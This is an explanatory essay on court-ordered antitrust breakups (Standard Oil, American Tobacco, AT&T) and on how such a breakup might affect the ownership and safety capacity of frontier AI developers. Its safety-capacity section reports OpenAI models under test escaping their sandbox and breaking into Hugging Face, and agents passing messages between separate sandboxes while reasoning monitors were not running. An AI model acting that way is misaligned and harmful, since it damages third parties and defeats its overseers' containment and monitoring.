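# Antitrust Breakups and the Court-Ordered Restructuring of Frontier AI Developers

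## What a court-ordered breakup is, and how frontier AI developers are organized

In an antitrust breakup, a court divides a company after a finding or settlement under competition law. The court orders the owners to sell part of the business or to split it into separate companies, called successor companies. American courts have rarely ordered breakups. The best-known cases are Standard Oil, the refining combine that the Supreme Court ordered broken up in 1911, and AT&T, the telephone monopoly that agreed to be broken up in 1982. Later attempts to break up Microsoft, Google and Meta failed at various stages.

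No court has broken up a frontier AI developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Whether current statutes would allow a breakup is an open question, as is how one would affect the company's ability to find, fix and contain dangers in its own models.

### The statutes and who may sue

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the oldest federal antitrust law. Its Section 1 covers agreements between separate parties, outlawing every "contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, explains in its overview of the statutes that the Supreme Court long ago limited this ban to unreasonable restraints. A literal reading would forbid two shopkeepers from forming a partnership. A few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing among competitors, are illegal regardless of the justification.

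Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids a company, even one acting alone, from monopolizing a market or attempting to. A monopoly is illegal only if the company won or kept it by something other than a better product, business skill or luck, for instance by paying every shop in the country not to stock a rival's goods.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which Congress passed in 1914, prohibits mergers and acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The word "may" allows a plaintiff to challenge a deal over probable harm before the harm occurs. Section 7 also covers purchases of part of a company's stock, which matters for AI developers because several of their suppliers own stakes in them. A deal between a supplier and its customer can also harm competition, for example by giving the merged firm access to its rivals' sensitive information.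 However, the legal standards for such deals are not firmly settled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law*.

The Department of Justice can bring these cases under the Sherman Act. The FTC can bring nearly the same cases under the FTC Act, which only it enforces, because every Sherman Act violation also violates that act. State attorneys general can sue under federal law and their own states' statutes. Private parties, including competitors, can sue for three times their losses and for an order against the conduct. In *California v. American Stores* (1990), the Supreme Court held that such an order may include a forced sale, so a state or a rival could ask for a breakup even if the federal government did not seek one.

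### From complaint to appeal

A monopoly case starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff names the market and the conduct at issue. In the liability phase a judge, usually sitting without a jury, decides whether the company broke the law. If it did, a remedy phase follows, often with its own evidence. That phase ends in a decree, the court's final order stating what the company must do. Either side may appeal, and an appeals court can uphold the finding of liability but throw out the remedy, as happened with the order to break up Microsoft. The parties can also settle at any point. A consent decree is a decree that the parties negotiated and the court approved.

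This process takes years. The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google over search under Section 2 in October 2020 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The judge found Google liable in August 2024 and ruled on remedies in September 2025, almost five years after the filing and before any appeal. ChatGPT has been on the market for four years. If plaintiffs sued an AI developer today, the court might well end up dividing a company whose models, products and rivals had all changed since the complaint.

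### Structural and conduct remedies

Suppose one company owns every gas station in a town and has kept its monopoly by making fuel wholesalers promise to supply nobody else. A judge could order it to sell half the stations to a new owner. This sale is called a divestiture, and it is a structural remedy because it changes who owns the stations. The judge could instead forbid the exclusive promises, which would be a conduct remedy, or what many lawyers call a "behavioral" one. The FTC and Department of Justice make the same distinction in a joint paper on monopoly remedies, and they classify divestitures and breakups as structural.

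The two remedies differ most clearly after the order takes effect. Once the stations have a new owner, that owner has its own reasons to compete, so the judge has little left to supervise. A ban on exclusive promises needs continued monitoring, because the company still profits from evading it. But a judge can rewrite a bad ban the next year, while a divided company is hard to put back together.

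The goals of an antitrust remedy are less disputed than which kind of remedy achieves them. In a 2008 report on monopoly law, the Department of Justice listed the goals as stopping the wrongful conduct, preventing its return and reopening the market to competition. The department withdrew the report in 2009 as too lenient toward dominant companies, but the report's discussion of goals relies on Supreme Court language that still stands. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Court wrote that adequate relief should also deprive the defendant of the benefits of its illegal conduct and "break up or render impotent the monopoly power". Lawyers usually summarize these goals as ending the illegal conduct, denying the defendant its fruits and restoring competition.

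A conduct remedy serves the first aim well but often serves the other two poorly. The gas company, for example, may stop demanding exclusive promises and still own every station. This is the long-standing argument for breakups. Whether it justifies one in a given case depends on what the plaintiff must prove about the link between the conduct and the monopoly, which was the deciding issue in the Microsoft breakup.

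### Who owns and controls the leading developers

A structural remedy works on ownership, so it matters who owns the developers now. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group sit inside much larger companies. The other three leading developers have shareholders and governing documents of their own, which OpenAI's *Our structure*, Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describe. As of early December 2026 the arrangements look like this:

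| Developer | Legal position | Who controls it | Large holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, Google's parent company | Alphabet | None of its own |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, not yet on the stock market | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director and can replace them at any time | Foundation 26%, Microsoft about 27% (October 2025, from OpenAI) |
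| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, on the stock market since November 2026 | A trust elects four of seven directors; the founders' special share decides the other three seats | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, neither with ordinary votes (from Zinner) |
| Meta | AI work inside Meta itself | Meta | None of its own |
| SpaceX with xAI | One company, on the stock market since June 2026 | Elon Musk, with about 84% of the votes (from Parekh) | Musk; public shareholders |

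A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI took that form in October 2025, after almost a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Those officials had a say because a nonprofit controlled the business, and no antitrust claim was involved. The change is still the closest any frontier developer has come to an official restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the outcome, counts 20 concessions that the two states obtained.

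How much control the Foundation has in practice is debatable. The *OpenAI Report Card*, produced by critics, says that only two of the Foundation's 11 board members, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, do not also sit on the company's board. The Foundation also has a large financial stake in the company's value. *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, of the roughly $167 billion it held at the end of 2025, $140.2 billion was in equity and the rest was in rights to further shares.

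The ownership percentages may already be out of date, because OpenAI has raised more money since the restructuring. However, Microsoft's report for its 2026 fiscal year still puts its stake at 27%, according to CentrumXP in *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*. A stock listing would also change the percentages. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June, and Parekh expects the listing in 2027.

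Anthropic's arrangement is more unusual, and the company calls it "novel" in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. The seven founders together own a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters but no claim on profits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which would make the trust's majority less secure than it looks.

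Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares with a full claim on profits but generally no vote. Those shares generally become ordinary voting shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. If a court ordered Google to sell its stake, the sale would therefore create new votes, but the founders' share would still carry 50.1% of all votes.

Companies can influence an AI developer through business ties as well as votes. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, argues that the large technology companies keep their stakes below control only because control would raise concerns, and that the stakes serve as hedges on their own AI work. Siegler is guessing at the motive, but Anthropic has disclosed the ties. It told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" (quoted in EconoTimes, *Anthropic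 Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Suppliers also have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses rent. Zinner points out that having such rights does not show that a supplier has used them as pressure.

The last row of the table may be out of date by the end of the month, because SpaceX may merge with Tesla, the carmaker Musk also runs. Musk has argued that a merger would deepen the companies' cooperation on chips, robotics and software, as *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion* (Rao and Hoffman, 2026) reported in October. By late November directors were negotiating, with the goal of reaching a deal by year's end. Parekh estimates that Musk would hold about 74% of the votes in the combined company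 if SpaceX's high-vote shares carried over. After a merger, xAI would be one division of a company that also makes rockets and cars.

A breakup would therefore mean different things for these five companies. At Alphabet or Meta, a court could separate the AI unit from its parent. Anthropic has no parent, so a court would have to either sever its ties to investors and suppliers or split the company itself.

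### Safety capacity

A developer's safety capacity consists of the staff, compute, access to models, procedures and authority it uses to find, fix and contain dangers in its models. Compute means the chips and data centers that train and run the models. OpenAI's troubles in 2026 illustrate most of these parts. On July 21 the company disclosed that models under test had escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broken into the systems of at least one other company, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain has assembled much of the public chronology and interprets it harshly.

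Staff matter because someone has to notice problems and understand them. In May a team at OpenAI saw that agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) were leaving one another messages from supposedly separate sandboxes, but the team did not understand what this meant. In late June responders traced suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI's head of safety systems announced a departure days before the break-in.

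Testing also uses a lot of compute because it consists largely of running the model, often in many copies at once. Roughly 1,200 agents took part in the message exchange during OpenAI's tests. Monitoring them takes additional compute. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors for models' written-out reasoning did not run on these evaluations.

Testers need access to the model itself, preferably before its public release. In November OpenAI announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the rules. Only a company that holds the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, can grant this kind of access. A successor company that received the safety team but not the weights would have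 no model for the team to examine.

The clearest example of such procedures is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's written rules for deciding when a model is safe to release. When a model named Astra approached the framework's "critical" level of skill at cyberattacks, OpenAI paused some training and testing. The critics acknowledge the pause but object that the framework had not yet set out safeguards for a model at that level, so the company was improvising them.

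The fifth is authority, without which the other four produce only advice. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to hold back a model. Kolter, its chair, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had met no pushback. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General supports this authority by requiring the company's directors to consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters.

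The committee's authority covers the company "and its controlled affiliates". If a breakup created an independent successor company, the committee would not oversee it unless the decree or a new agreement extended the committee's authority to it.

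## Standard Oil, 1911: dividing a company along its existing subsidiaries

When the Supreme Court upheld the order to break up Standard Oil in May 1911, the company already consisted of dozens of separate corporations, and one parent held nearly all the shares in most of them. The judges ended the parent's control over the other companies and left each one as it was, so they did not have to decide who should get which refinery or pipeline. The legal separation took only months, but competition among the companies took much longer to appear.

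### From trust to holding company

John D. Rockefeller and several partners founded Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870 to refine crude oil, mainly into kerosene for lamps. By 1880 the company had acquired at least 80% of American refining capacity, according to *Technological Innovation and Monopolization* (Scherer, 2005). In 1882 the owners of Standard and its many affiliates transferred their shares to a few trustees, who ran the whole group as one business. Antitrust law takes its name from such trusts. An Ohio court later ruled Standard's trust invalid.

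The owners then rebuilt the group in New Jersey. According to the economist George Bittlingmayer, an 1888 law there had laid the legal basis for the holding company, a corporation that exists to own stock in other corporations. In about 1899, according to the decree of the U.S. Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Missouri in *United States v. Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey*, the owners raised the capital stock of the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey from $10 million to $100 million, and shareholders in 19 other companies exchanged their shares for shares in the New Jersey company. Each of the 19 kept its own charter and stock, but the New Jersey company now controlled them all.

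### The ruling and the decree

The federal government sued Standard Oil in November 1906 and rejected an offer to settle in 1907. Four circuit judges in St. Louis ruled against Standard in November 1909, and Standard appealed. Its lawyers argued that the company had grown through better refining methods and lower costs. As Scherer points out, neither court resolved that claim. The Supreme Court complained of a "jungle of conflicting testimony" covering 40 years and decided the case on Standard's conduct and intent.

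In *Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey v. United States* (1911), the Court limited Section 1 to unreasonable restraints. It found that Standard had set out to drive rivals from the business, and upheld the finding that it had violated both Section 1 and Section 2. The 1899 exchange of shares was itself part of the violation, because it had put potential competitors under one owner. Reversing the exchange was therefore a fairly obvious remedy.

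The judges broke up Standard Oil indirectly. Their decree barred the parent company, Standard Oil of New Jersey, from voting its stock in 37 named subsidiaries or influencing them in any other way, and barred the subsidiaries from paying it dividends. This made the shares nearly useless to the parent. The judges left it one option, which was to distribute the shares "ratably", or pro rata, to its own shareholders.

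An investor with 1% of the New Jersey company would therefore receive 1% of its stake in each subsidiary. The New Jersey company owned all of Atlantic Refining, so this investor would get 1% of Atlantic. It owned about 69% of Waters-Pierce Oil, so the investor would get about 0.69% of that company. Dividing the company this way did not require finding buyers or agreeing on prices.

The U.S. Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Missouri had given the companies 30 days to complete the breakup and barred them from interstate trade until they finished. The Supreme Court thought the deadline too short and feared that halting the oil trade would hurt the public. The circuit court's supplemental decree of 1911 therefore dropped the trading ban and gave the companies six months from June 21, or longer if the court approved. The circuit court also kept jurisdiction to enforce compliance.

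A separate section of the decree prohibited the companies from recombining. They could not sell their businesses to one another, place their stock with a common trustee, or issue a single certificate for shares in several of them. They also could not agree on prices, transport rates or quantities. But one person could still own separate shares in every company, and the pro rata distribution guaranteed that many people would.

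Historians disagree about how many companies the breakup produced. Crandall (2001), in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, counts 38, which equals the 37 subsidiaries in the decree plus the parent. Scherer and most others count 34. The decree's tables of stockholdings list no shares for three of the 37 subsidiaries, one of which was a partnership, and this would explain most of the difference. The figure of 34 is the better count of independent successor companies.

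### Same owners, same territories

Dividing Standard this way was easy because each subsidiary already had its own stock, books, plants and managers, and could operate after the separation much as before. Not all the subsidiaries were complete oil companies. Some refined and sold oil in one region, while at least eight mainly ran pipelines. Standard protested that many of the pieces could not compete alone and that its pipelines were designed to work as one network. The courts rejected these complaints.

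The successor companies also kept their old sales territories and their old owners. Suppose an investor held a tenth of Standard of Indiana and a tenth of Standard of Ohio. If Standard of Indiana cut its prices to win customers in Ohio, the investor would gain on one holding and lose on the other, but the lower prices would reduce the two companies' combined profit, so the investor would have little reason to want a price war.

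The Federal Trade Commission (1917) investigated a jump in gasoline prices by examining prices, supply, costs and earnings across the country for 1915. Prices had risen by 75% to 85% in the second half of that year, more than costs had. It found that the Standard companies had divided the country into 11 marketing territories along state lines and did not seriously compete with one another in selling gasoline. A comparatively small group of people owned most of the shares in each company, and several important officers had large holdings in the other Standard companies.

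The commission called the lack of competition an "appreciable factor" in the price increase. It also blamed more expensive crude oil, rising consumption, and large stocks of crude that companies had bought cheaply and kept off the market. The 1915 figures are therefore poor evidence of how much the shared ownership raised prices for drivers, but much better evidence that four years of legal separation had not made the companies rivals.

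The commission proposed remedies for what the decree had left out. Congress could, for example, let the Attorney General reopen old antitrust cases, forbid common ownership of companies that had belonged to a dissolved combination, or take away the votes of people who owned stock in several potential competitors. In the long run, the commission preferred to separate the ownership of pipelines from the rest of the industry. The 1911 judges could probably have avoided some of the problem by requiring sales to outside buyers, but finding buyers for more than 30 companies would have taken far longer than mailing out shares.

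### Whether the breakup increased competition

Crandall argues that the breakup had no visible effect on oil prices or output. Standard was already losing ground, because drillers had found huge oil fields in Texas, Oklahoma, Kansas and California, far from its strongholds in Pennsylvania and Ohio. Its share of refining capacity fell from 82% to 64% in the first 12 years of the century. The decline was uneven across products:

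| Product | Standard's share of sales, 1899 | Average share, 1906–1911 |
|---|---|---|
| Kerosene | 85% | 75% |
| Gasoline | 85% | 66% |
| Fuel oil | 85% | 31% |

These figures suggest that the court's order was not responsible for all of the later competition. But they do not show what would have happened if Standard had stayed whole, since a single company with two-thirds of gasoline sales might have defended its position better than 34 separate ones. Crandall was a consultant to Microsoft, which was fighting its own breakup order when the paper appeared.

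Another test is whether Standard's shares fell as the case went against it, as they should have if investors expected the breakup to end monopoly profits. *The Competitive Effects of Trust-Busting* (Burns, 1977) used portfolios of shares to study the dissolutions of this period. *Titan Agonistes* (Reksulak and colleagues, 2004) examined the main events in Standard's case and found no abnormal returns larger than chance could explain.

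Rockefeller's fortune also tripled after the ruling, from about $300 million in May 1911 to more than $900 million by the end of 1913, according to *Reappraising Standard Oil*, a critique from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization. *Reappraising Standard Oil* presents the increase as a sign that the remedy failed, but it also reports that Reksulak and colleagues tested several explanations, including that investors expected the breakup to be ineffective, and found support for none of them. Share prices are also hard to rely on here because Standard was not listed on the New York Stock Exchange and issued no annual reports to stockholders, so investors had little information to price its shares with.

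The most useful study, Comanor and Scherer's *Rewriting History* (1995), compares Standard's successors with United States Steel, a similarly famous combination that the government sued but failed to break up. It tracks market shares in both industries, along with productivity growth, plant sizes, profit margins and net exports, from 1899 through 1939.

At first the oil and steel industries performed about equally well. But by the 1930s, competition in oil refining had intensified, and the Standard companies had stopped losing market share. U.S. Steel remained sluggish, with prices high enough for rivals to undercut comfortably, and its market share steadily fell. Comanor and Scherer conclude that the breakup of Standard Oil was clearly beneficial in the long run and did little harm in the short run.

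This evidence deserves more weight than the simple before-and-after figures, though it compares only two industries. Oil had new fields and a boom in car ownership to attract competitors, while steel had no close equivalent. Still, the finding fits well with what the commission saw in 1917, because if common owners and old territories held back competition at first, the benefits should have arrived late.

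### Burton's cracking process

The best-known argument that the breakup freed innovation concerns William Burton, a chemist who ran production at Standard of Indiana. Refiners at the time could turn only a limited part of each barrel of crude into gasoline. In about 1909, Burton invented thermal cracking, which yields much more gasoline by using heat to break the heavier molecules in oil into lighter ones.

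*Standard Oil as a Technological Innovator* (Scherer, 2011) reports that Standard of Indiana asked the New York headquarters for $1 million to develop and install the equipment. Headquarters refused because it considered the process too risky. The project went ahead only after Standard of Indiana became independent in 1912. The company then licensed the process widely, including to competitors, and refiners used it to make 91 million barrels of gasoline between 1913 and 1920.

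The episode is unusually good evidence about who could block a project, because the inventor, the plant and the proposal stayed the same, and the decision changed once the New York headquarters no longer had a say. But Burton made his invention before the breakup, so the breakup affected its adoption rather than its discovery.

The market had also changed by the time Indiana went ahead. American factories built 43,000 passenger cars in 1907 and 356,000 in 1912. Gasoline rose from 9.5 cents a gallon in October 1911 to 17 cents in January 1913. Headquarters might well have approved the same request under those conditions. Its objection was also reasonable, since it had worried about the danger of the process as well as the money.

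Patent counts give a broader view of innovation than a single invention. Scherer found that the number of refining patents stagnated during Standard's dominance and grew again after 1911. Standard companies accounted for at most 12% of refining patents from 1875 to 1899, even though they owned most of the industry's capacity. Patent counts miss unpatented improvements, but these figures give little support to the idea that Standard's size made it a great inventor.

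It is less clear whether the breakup caused the later growth. In *Do court-ordered breakups spur innovation?*, the economist Leon Taylor used a regression on yearly data from 1876 through 1922 to separate the effect of the breakup from that of demand for oil. The estimated effect of the breakup was about three fewer patents a year, with a standard error of 15, so it was indistinguishable from zero. Oil output two years earlier strongly predicted patents. Over a longer period the estimate for the breakup became positive, but Taylor warns that the breakup's effect is hard to separate from the general passage of time. The Burton case supports the narrow claim that a breakup can remove a head office's veto over a good project, but the evidence that the breakup made the whole industry more inventive is weak.

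### American Tobacco and the use of existing boundaries

The Supreme Court decided a second large monopoly case in the same month, against American Tobacco. This company needed a different kind of division because it had merged many of the businesses it bought into its own operations. Distributing the shares of its subsidiaries would have left a very large manufacturer in place, so someone had to divide its factories and brands among separate companies.

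The Court left that job to the trial judges. According to Justia's summary of the case, it gave them at most eight months to find a plan and allowed them to use an injunction or put the business in receivership if necessary. The U.S. Circuit Court's opinion in *United States v. American Tobacco Co.* (1911) records that the company filed the plan they considered two weeks before the hearing, where outsiders could also comment. The judges had little time to check a division that the company understood far better than they did.

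In November 1911 the court divided American Tobacco's assets among several companies, including a new American Tobacco, Liggett and Myers, P. Lorillard and R. J. Reynolds, as NCpedia's *United States v. American Tobacco Co.* describes. The court could detach Reynolds easily because it was already a company. The court had to split the snuff business among three companies, two of them new, according to an account on the website of the bookseller Menrva Books.

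This more laborious method did not secure lasting competition either. Quimbee's *American Tobacco Co. v. United States* summarizes a 1946 Supreme Court case involving American, Liggett and Reynolds, which by then together made at least 68% of the country's cigarettes. The Court upheld their convictions for conspiring to monopolize the trade.

Existing corporate boundaries thus solve the practical problem of dividing a company, but they may not be good for competition. Standard had drawn its own to suit a business whose parts did not compete with one another. A court that uses existing boundaries can act quickly, but it should expect the new companies to behave at first much as they did under the old owner. It could instead draw new boundaries to try to create stronger competitors, but it would then depend on the defendant's knowledge of its own business.

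Courts have mostly broken up businesses that could be divided along existing lines. Crandall found 63 government monopolization cases between 1890 and 1996 that ended in divestiture or dissolution. In 43, separate firms had coordinated their prices, and in 17 the monopoly had come from mergers. Only three involved a single company that had gained its power without mergers or collusion, and one of those was AT&T, which already had regional operating companies. In 1953 a judge refused to break up United Shoe Machinery partly because it made all its machines in one plant. An AI developer whose products all run on the same model weights could be similarly hard to divide.

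## AT&T, 1982–1984: dividing a company by function

Like Standard Oil, AT&T already consisted of separate companies when it agreed to a breakup in January 1982. It owned 22 local telephone companies outright. Each one also carried long-distance calls within its state and owned telephones in its customers' homes. AT&T was going to keep those two businesses, so the settlement required dividing every local company as well as releasing it. AT&T made most of the decisions about how to divide them and finished the separation in just under two years.

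### The Bell System and the 1974 suit

*The American Telephone and Telegraph Company Divestiture* (Gilroy, 1984) describes the parts of the Bell System, as AT&T and its subsidiaries were known. The local companies connected homes and businesses to the network. A division called Long Lines carried calls between states, Western Electric made the equipment, and Bell Laboratories did the research. At the end of 1983 the group was the largest corporation in the world, with $149.5 billion in assets, almost a million employees and 87 million telephone lines.

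Regulators, who controlled telephone prices, allowed long-distance rates far above cost so that the profits could hold down the price of local service (Crandall 2002). Those high rates attracted competitors, most importantly MCI, which started with private lines between Chicago and St. Louis. To reach customers in the two cities, MCI needed connections to the local lines of Illinois Bell and Southwestern Bell. AT&T owned both companies and also sold long-distance service between the two cities.

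This conflict of interest was central to the monopolization suit that the Justice Department filed in November 1974. The department argued that AT&T used its local monopoly to hold back rivals in long distance and in two equipment markets. It alleged that AT&T refused long-distance rivals some connections and provided others at inferior quality or questionable prices.

The first equipment market was for telephones and other devices on customers' premises. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service, ruled that customers could attach their own devices to the network. AT&T then required these customers to use a protective connector, which it supplied itself. The government's evidence indicated that the connectors were slow to arrive and overpriced, and that AT&T did not require them for identical equipment that it sold. The FCC eventually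 replaced the connector requirement with a registration program, and AT&T could not prove at trial that the network had suffered any harm. The second market was for switches and other equipment that telephone companies buy. The government presented proof that AT&T forced its local companies to choose Western Electric even when competitors' products were better or cheaper.

AT&T replied that it was preventing "creamskimming". It charged average rates across the country, so busy routes helped pay for quiet ones, and a rival could undercut it by serving only the busy routes. AT&T believed the FCC wanted this averaging. Harold Greene, the federal judge who heard the case, was not persuaded. He noted that the FCC had clearly begun to promote competition by the mid-1970s and had never directly prohibited AT&T from pricing each route separately.

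### Why the 1956 decree had not settled the matter

The government had sued once before, in 1949, to separate Western Electric from AT&T. That case ended in 1956 with a consent decree that let AT&T keep Western Electric. The decree confined AT&T to regulated communications services, limited Western Electric to making equipment for the Bell System, and required the companies to license their patents.

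Greene's August 1982 opinion in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co.* recounts how AT&T obtained these terms. According to a memorandum by AT&T's general counsel, the Attorney General said in 1953 that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case" and suggested that AT&T could easily find practices to give up without real injury to its business.

The 1956 decree kept AT&T out of other industries, but AT&T still controlled the local lines and had reasons to favor its own equipment and long-distance service. When independent competitors appeared in the late 1960s, they needed fair access to those lines, which the decree's main terms did not address. Greene later called the relief "patently inadequate".

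### A settlement that AT&T wanted

The second case did not go to trial until January 1981. The government called almost 100 witnesses and AT&T about 250. In September 1981 Greene refused to dismiss the case and wrote that the government's evidence showed violations "in a number of ways over a lengthy period of time". AT&T still had the chance to rebut that evidence, but the two sides settled on January 8, 1982, a few weeks before the trial was due to end. The court therefore never made a final finding of liability, and AT&T admitted nothing.

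AT&T's executives most wanted to keep Western Electric and Bell Laboratories and were most willing to give up the local telephone companies, according to *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, a history from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. The local companies were less profitable and would become even less valuable if competition eroded their subsidy from long distance. The executives also wanted to escape the 1956 decree, which barred AT&T from selling computers. William Baxter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, also favored separating the local companies, because he feared that AT&T would use steady profits from regulated local service to undercut rivals in other markets.

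The settlement kept the local companies out of long distance, manufacturing and information services through line-of-business restrictions, which bar a company from named markets. Because the local companies sold no long-distance service and made no equipment, they had little reason to favor AT&T's over competitors'.

The settlement also required the local companies to give every long-distance carrier access "equal in type, quality, and price" to AT&T's. The final decree, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982), gave them until September 1985 to provide equal access on a third of their lines and until September 1986 to provide it on the rest where a carrier requested it. They could seek exceptions for old or small switches.

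Under the Tunney Act of 1974, a judge must decide whether a settlement of a federal antitrust case is in the public interest. AT&T and the Justice Department argued that the act did not apply to their settlement, and Judge Greene called their reasoning "disingenuous". The settlement drew more than 600 public comments. Greene obtained ten changes by making them a condition of his approval, since he could not rewrite the agreement himself.

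Several of the changes made the local companies financially stronger. They gained the profitable Yellow Pages directories and the right to sell telephones, though not to make them. Greene limited most of them to a debt ratio of about 45%, so that AT&T could not load them with its borrowing. They could also enter a restricted market if they showed "no substantial possibility" of using their monopoly to impede competition there. For its part, AT&T had to stay out of electronic publishing over its own lines for at least seven years. Both sides accepted the changes, and Greene approved the decree on August 24, 1982. The main businesses ended up as follows:

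| Business | Owner after the breakup |
|---|---|
| Local calls, and connections for long-distance carriers | Regional companies |
| Toll calls within a local calling area | Regional companies |
| Bell long-distance service between calling areas | AT&T |
| Rented telephones already in customers' homes | AT&T |
| Sale of new telephones | Both |
| Equipment manufacturing and Bell Laboratories | AT&T |
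| Yellow Pages and cellular service | Regional companies |

### Dividing the network

The decree did not specify the number of successor companies. AT&T proposed seven regional companies in February 1982, before Greene had approved the decree, and named their chief executives in May. It filed its full plan of reorganization that December. Greene requested six more changes, including giving the regional companies most rights to the Bell name, and approved the plan in August 1983.

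The plan required a precise boundary between local and long-distance service, so AT&T divided its territory into 161 calling areas, each covering neighboring communities with common social and economic ties. A calling area could not cross a state line or combine substantial parts of two metropolitan areas without the court's permission. Regional companies carried calls within each area, while AT&T and its competitors carried calls between them. Greene approved the map with minor changes.

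Some of these areas covered entire states. According to the Cato Institute's *Twisted Pair*, calls within the areas brought in about 25% of all long-distance revenue, and the regional companies still had a monopoly on almost all of this business. The breakup therefore left a sizable part of long distance under monopoly, although it was supposed to separate monopoly services from competitive ones.

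AT&T then had to sort the equipment, staff and accounts inside each local company by whether they served local calling or something else. Its planning chief, Morris Tanenbaum, said in Time's *Stalking New Markets*, "Now we will have to divide everything into two pieces." Many buildings and switches did both jobs. The decree prohibited joint ownership, and under one of Greene's changes, a shared asset went to the local company if it was used mostly for local service. Otherwise AT&T kept it. Under the plan, the owner could lease capacity to the other side for up to eight years.

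This rule did not always produce a sensible result, as Greene's 1983 opinion in *United States v. Western Electric Co.* illustrates. Some objectors wanted AT&T to hand over all of its most advanced large switches so that the local companies could offer equal access. Most of the local companies did not want the switches, because a large switch would leave a company with expensive unused capacity if AT&T stopped leasing part of it, and building a smaller one was often cheaper. But New England Telephone calculated that receiving AT&T's switch in Cambridge, Massachusetts, would save it $20 million to $25 million, so Greene overrode the rule and assigned the switch to the company.

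Greene relied on the successor companies' managers, as well as AT&T, for information about the network. Those managers still worked for the Bell System, but Greene concluded that they had made their choices without pressure from AT&T.

Shortly before the split, the companies were still dividing everything from telephone exchanges to trucks, paper clips and brooms, according to Time's *Click Ma Is Ringing Off*. The local companies received about $115.5 billion in assets, or 77% of the total, and 60% to 70% of the employees. Each regional company had $15 billion to $21 billion in assets and roughly 75,000 to 99,000 employees. AT&T kept about $34 billion in assets and 373,000 employees.

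*The Divestiture of American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (Gilroy, 1983) reports that AT&T had 3.2 million shareholders. They kept their AT&T stock and received one share in each regional company for every ten AT&T shares. The successor companies therefore began with the same owners, as in 1911. But because there were so many shareholders, a small group was probably less able to coordinate the companies than Standard Oil's owners had been. The decree also barred AT&T from buying back any of the local companies.

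### Time and cost

The new companies began operating on January 1, 1984, just over nine years after the complaint and less than two years after the settlement. W. Brooke Tunstall, an AT&T insider, compared the work to taking apart a 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Day They Dismantled Ma Bell*. Kwoka and Ndungu's *Practical Lessons From the Impossible Breakup* (2026) uses the case to rebut the claim that dominant companies are too complex to divide, and argues that the breakup had minimal adverse effects.

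The AT&T breakup shows that a huge, tightly connected network can survive being divided. It is weaker evidence of how quickly a court could divide an unwilling company, because AT&T chose what to give up, wrote the plan and wanted the settlement to succeed. An unwilling defendant would have much less reason to share what it knows.

AT&T estimated that the local companies would need to spend $2.47 billion on equal access and $73 million on rearranging their networks to fit the new calling areas. It expected them to recover the money through access charges, the fees that long-distance carriers pay to use local lines. Greene was less certain, partly because AT&T might develop ways to reach customers without those lines. He therefore made AT&T responsible for any of these costs still unrecovered in January 1994, unless the local companies or their regulators had prevented the recovery.

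AT&T also took a $5.5 billion charge against its 1983 profits, most of it unrelated to the breakup. When AT&T first announced the charge, at $5.2 billion, Time's *Confusion for AT&T* attributed about $1.4 billion to accounting changes required by the divestiture and the rest to write-offs of old equipment. The cost of disruption is harder to measure. Crandall (2007), in *The AT&T Divestiture*, estimates that adjusting to the decree cost $5 billion in lost productivity in 1984 and 1985, and that later requests for waivers of its restrictions cost another $1.4 billion.

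### Prices, competition and later mergers

AT&T acknowledged having about 77% of long-distance revenue in 1981. New competitors had only about 8% of the market for service between cities (MCI had below 5%), and most of the rest belonged to established telephone companies that partnered with AT&T. After the breakup, MCI spent more than $5 billion building a nationwide network.

Crandall, one of the breakup's main critics, agrees that long-distance competition grew and prices fell. Crandall attributes the lower prices to the FCC's cuts in access charges, which reduced carriers' costs, but also writes that the divestiture exposed the folly of the FCC's pricing policy and forced it to make those cuts. Even by this account, the breakup deserves some credit for the lower prices.

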